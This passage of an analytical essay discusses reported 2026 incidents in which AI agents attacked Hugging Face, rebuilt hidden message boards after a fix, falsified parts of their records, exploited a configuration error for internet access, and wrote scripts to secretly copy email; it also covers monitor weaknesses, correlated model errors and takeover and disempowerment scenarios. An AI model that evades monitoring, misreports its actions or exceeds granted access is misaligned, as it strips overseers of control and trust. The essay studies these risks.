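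The company also found that adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT reduced their tendency to compromise computer systems during the test by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it also means that the agents were most dangerous inside the company, before a staged deployment to the public would have begun.

On the gloomier reading, OpenAI had the evidence it needed and failed to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents posting messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Their fix happened to delete the agents' messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests. Within days, the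 agents had rebuilt their message board. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that a problem might return after a first patch had suppressed it.

People also misjudged the attack at first. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent had been fairly cautious. A month later, Wijk and colleagues found that many agents knew the attack was out of bounds, and that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

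Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, gave the most alarming assessment. She wrote that, compared with what AI systems had done six months earlier, the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) includes her qualification that such a takeover would begin with the AI company itself. *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* reports that she was also unsure there would be another warning before it was too late. One reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* listed ways AI might take over, including engineered diseases and a robot coup, and thought most would not be available within six months.

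That objection seems right about the six months, but it doesn't address much of Cotra's worry. She was judging how far the agents would go and how well they worked together, while the reader was asking whether they had the means to win. Being "more than 50% of the way" is not a probability, and nobody knows whether the second half would be harder than the first.

Further warnings have followed. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching American government websites had acted in unexpected ways over the summer. Hours later it said it had paused training its latest models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links the pause to a different event, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet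 access. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

Three weeks later, METR and Redwood said that an earlier review had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 18 November, it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports.

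These incidents count against the idea that AI systems will show no dangerous behaviour until they are strong enough to take over. They are weaker evidence that people will learn quickly enough. OpenAI learned from each failure, but mostly about the route the agents had just used, and new routes kept appearing. None of the incidents tests Yudkowsky's central claim, because nobody has yet had to find out whether a fix made in a weak system still works in one that could take over.

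Whether other companies learn from such failures depends partly on what the first company chooses to publish. Platformer notes that OpenAI was under no obligation to reveal this much. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They acknowledge taking care not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but stand by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants companies to record such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

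### Whether any region would be spared

An island can keep out a disease by closing its border, but a faulty or hostile program can reach computers on every continent within minutes, as the CrowdStrike update did. A country that wanted to serve as a refuge would have to disconnect its essential systems in advance. Even then, an AI system that pursued some goal could, unlike a volcano or a virus, look for places that had escaped and try to reach them.

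Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He also warned that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). The failure would be worldwide in that few countries would escape it, but the damage would be less than 1 percent of what the world produces in a year. People would still have farms, factories and telephones to help them recover, unless the swarm attacked those too.

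Failures at several organizations don't always have a common cause. In November 2026, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase all had disruptions, and the American homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible. But the aviation agency traced its trouble to the installation of a router, JPMorgan Chase found a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a lack of network capacity.

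A common cause of failure is more likely when many organisations rely on the same few AI models. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may then happen together even if the organisations have no other connection. Using models from rival companies should help if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues tested this with more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had four choices, models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them.

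This matters most when one model checks another. Suppose two models each miss 10 percent of dangerous mistakes. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of the mistakes get past both. If the second model misses half of what the first misses, 5 percent get past both, and a third similar model may not help much.

The exam results may overstate the problem. Some questions have a wrong answer in the official key, and two excellent models will both be marked wrong on those for giving the same correct answer. As models improve, faulty keys could account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Sharing a wrong exam answer is also different from sharing a tendency to break into computers, for which the evidence so far is a list of cases. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, so the tendency does not come from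 methods peculiar to one company.

It is still reasonable to think that rival companies preserve some variety. They choose their own training data, safety methods and release dates, so one can stop while the others carry on, and each has a commercial reason to expose the others' faults. In July, a company that had not built the agents locked them out. Even among agents based on the same models, some joined the attack and others refused. But variety protects people only if the systems that behave well can restrain the ones that don't, and the agents that refused did not stop the 700 that carried out the attack.

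### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Yudkowsky writes as though a failure above the threshold would kill everyone, but a failure could be irreversible even if some people survived. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes.

| Outcome | What is lost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Every living human | Nothing for people to recover |
| Irreversible collapse of civilization | The capacity to keep or restore a viable civilization | Human survivors |
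| Permanent disempowerment | People's influence over the long-term future, and any realistic way to regain it | A large population, possibly a prosperous one |

On their account, a civilization can recover without regaining today's institutions or technology, as long as people have a viable future.

They argue that extinction needs its own explanation, because people live in many places and circumstances and some could adapt to almost anything. Anyone who predicts it has to show why nobody would intervene in time and why no group would survive. They lay out the path as a series of steps: an AI system starts to do something hazardous, this has serious effects in the world, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, the result is a catastrophe for civilization, and nobody recovers. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. The July incident got through the early steps but stopped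 when Hugging Face intervened.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate the path from the first hazardous activity to an existential catastrophe into six transitions. They give no probabilities, but the separation matters because the chance of the whole path depends heavily on the chance of each transition. If each had a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole path would have a 1.6 percent chance. If each had a 90 percent chance, it would be 53 percent. Yudkowsky would presumably say that the later steps are close to certain, because a system clever enough to defeat every attempt to stop it could also defeat attempts to recover. That seems plausible for the kind of system he has in mind, but not for a badly designed one that wrecks the world's computers and then stops working. The survivors would then be in much the same position as after any other disaster.

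The earlier findings on rebuilding assume that the disaster is over. If a hostile AI system were still running, it could interfere whenever survivors began to build something that threatened it, so their numbers, libraries and scrap metal would help them much less.

Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back. Delegation alone isn't disempowerment, since people may keep the right to overrule a system and the ability to replace it. According to the Hindustan Times, a September 2026 report by a United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI lost control in that sense for several days in July and then regained it. Such a loss could become permanent only if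 nobody were left who could shut the agents out, as Hugging Face did.

Gradual disempowerment would not fit Yudkowsky's picture of a single critical try. People might make thousands of small decisions to delegate to AI, each of which they could have reversed at the time. An unaffected region would be one where people still made their own decisions. That might leave it poorer than its neighbours, so its people would have to judge whether to keep refusing what the rest of the world was using.
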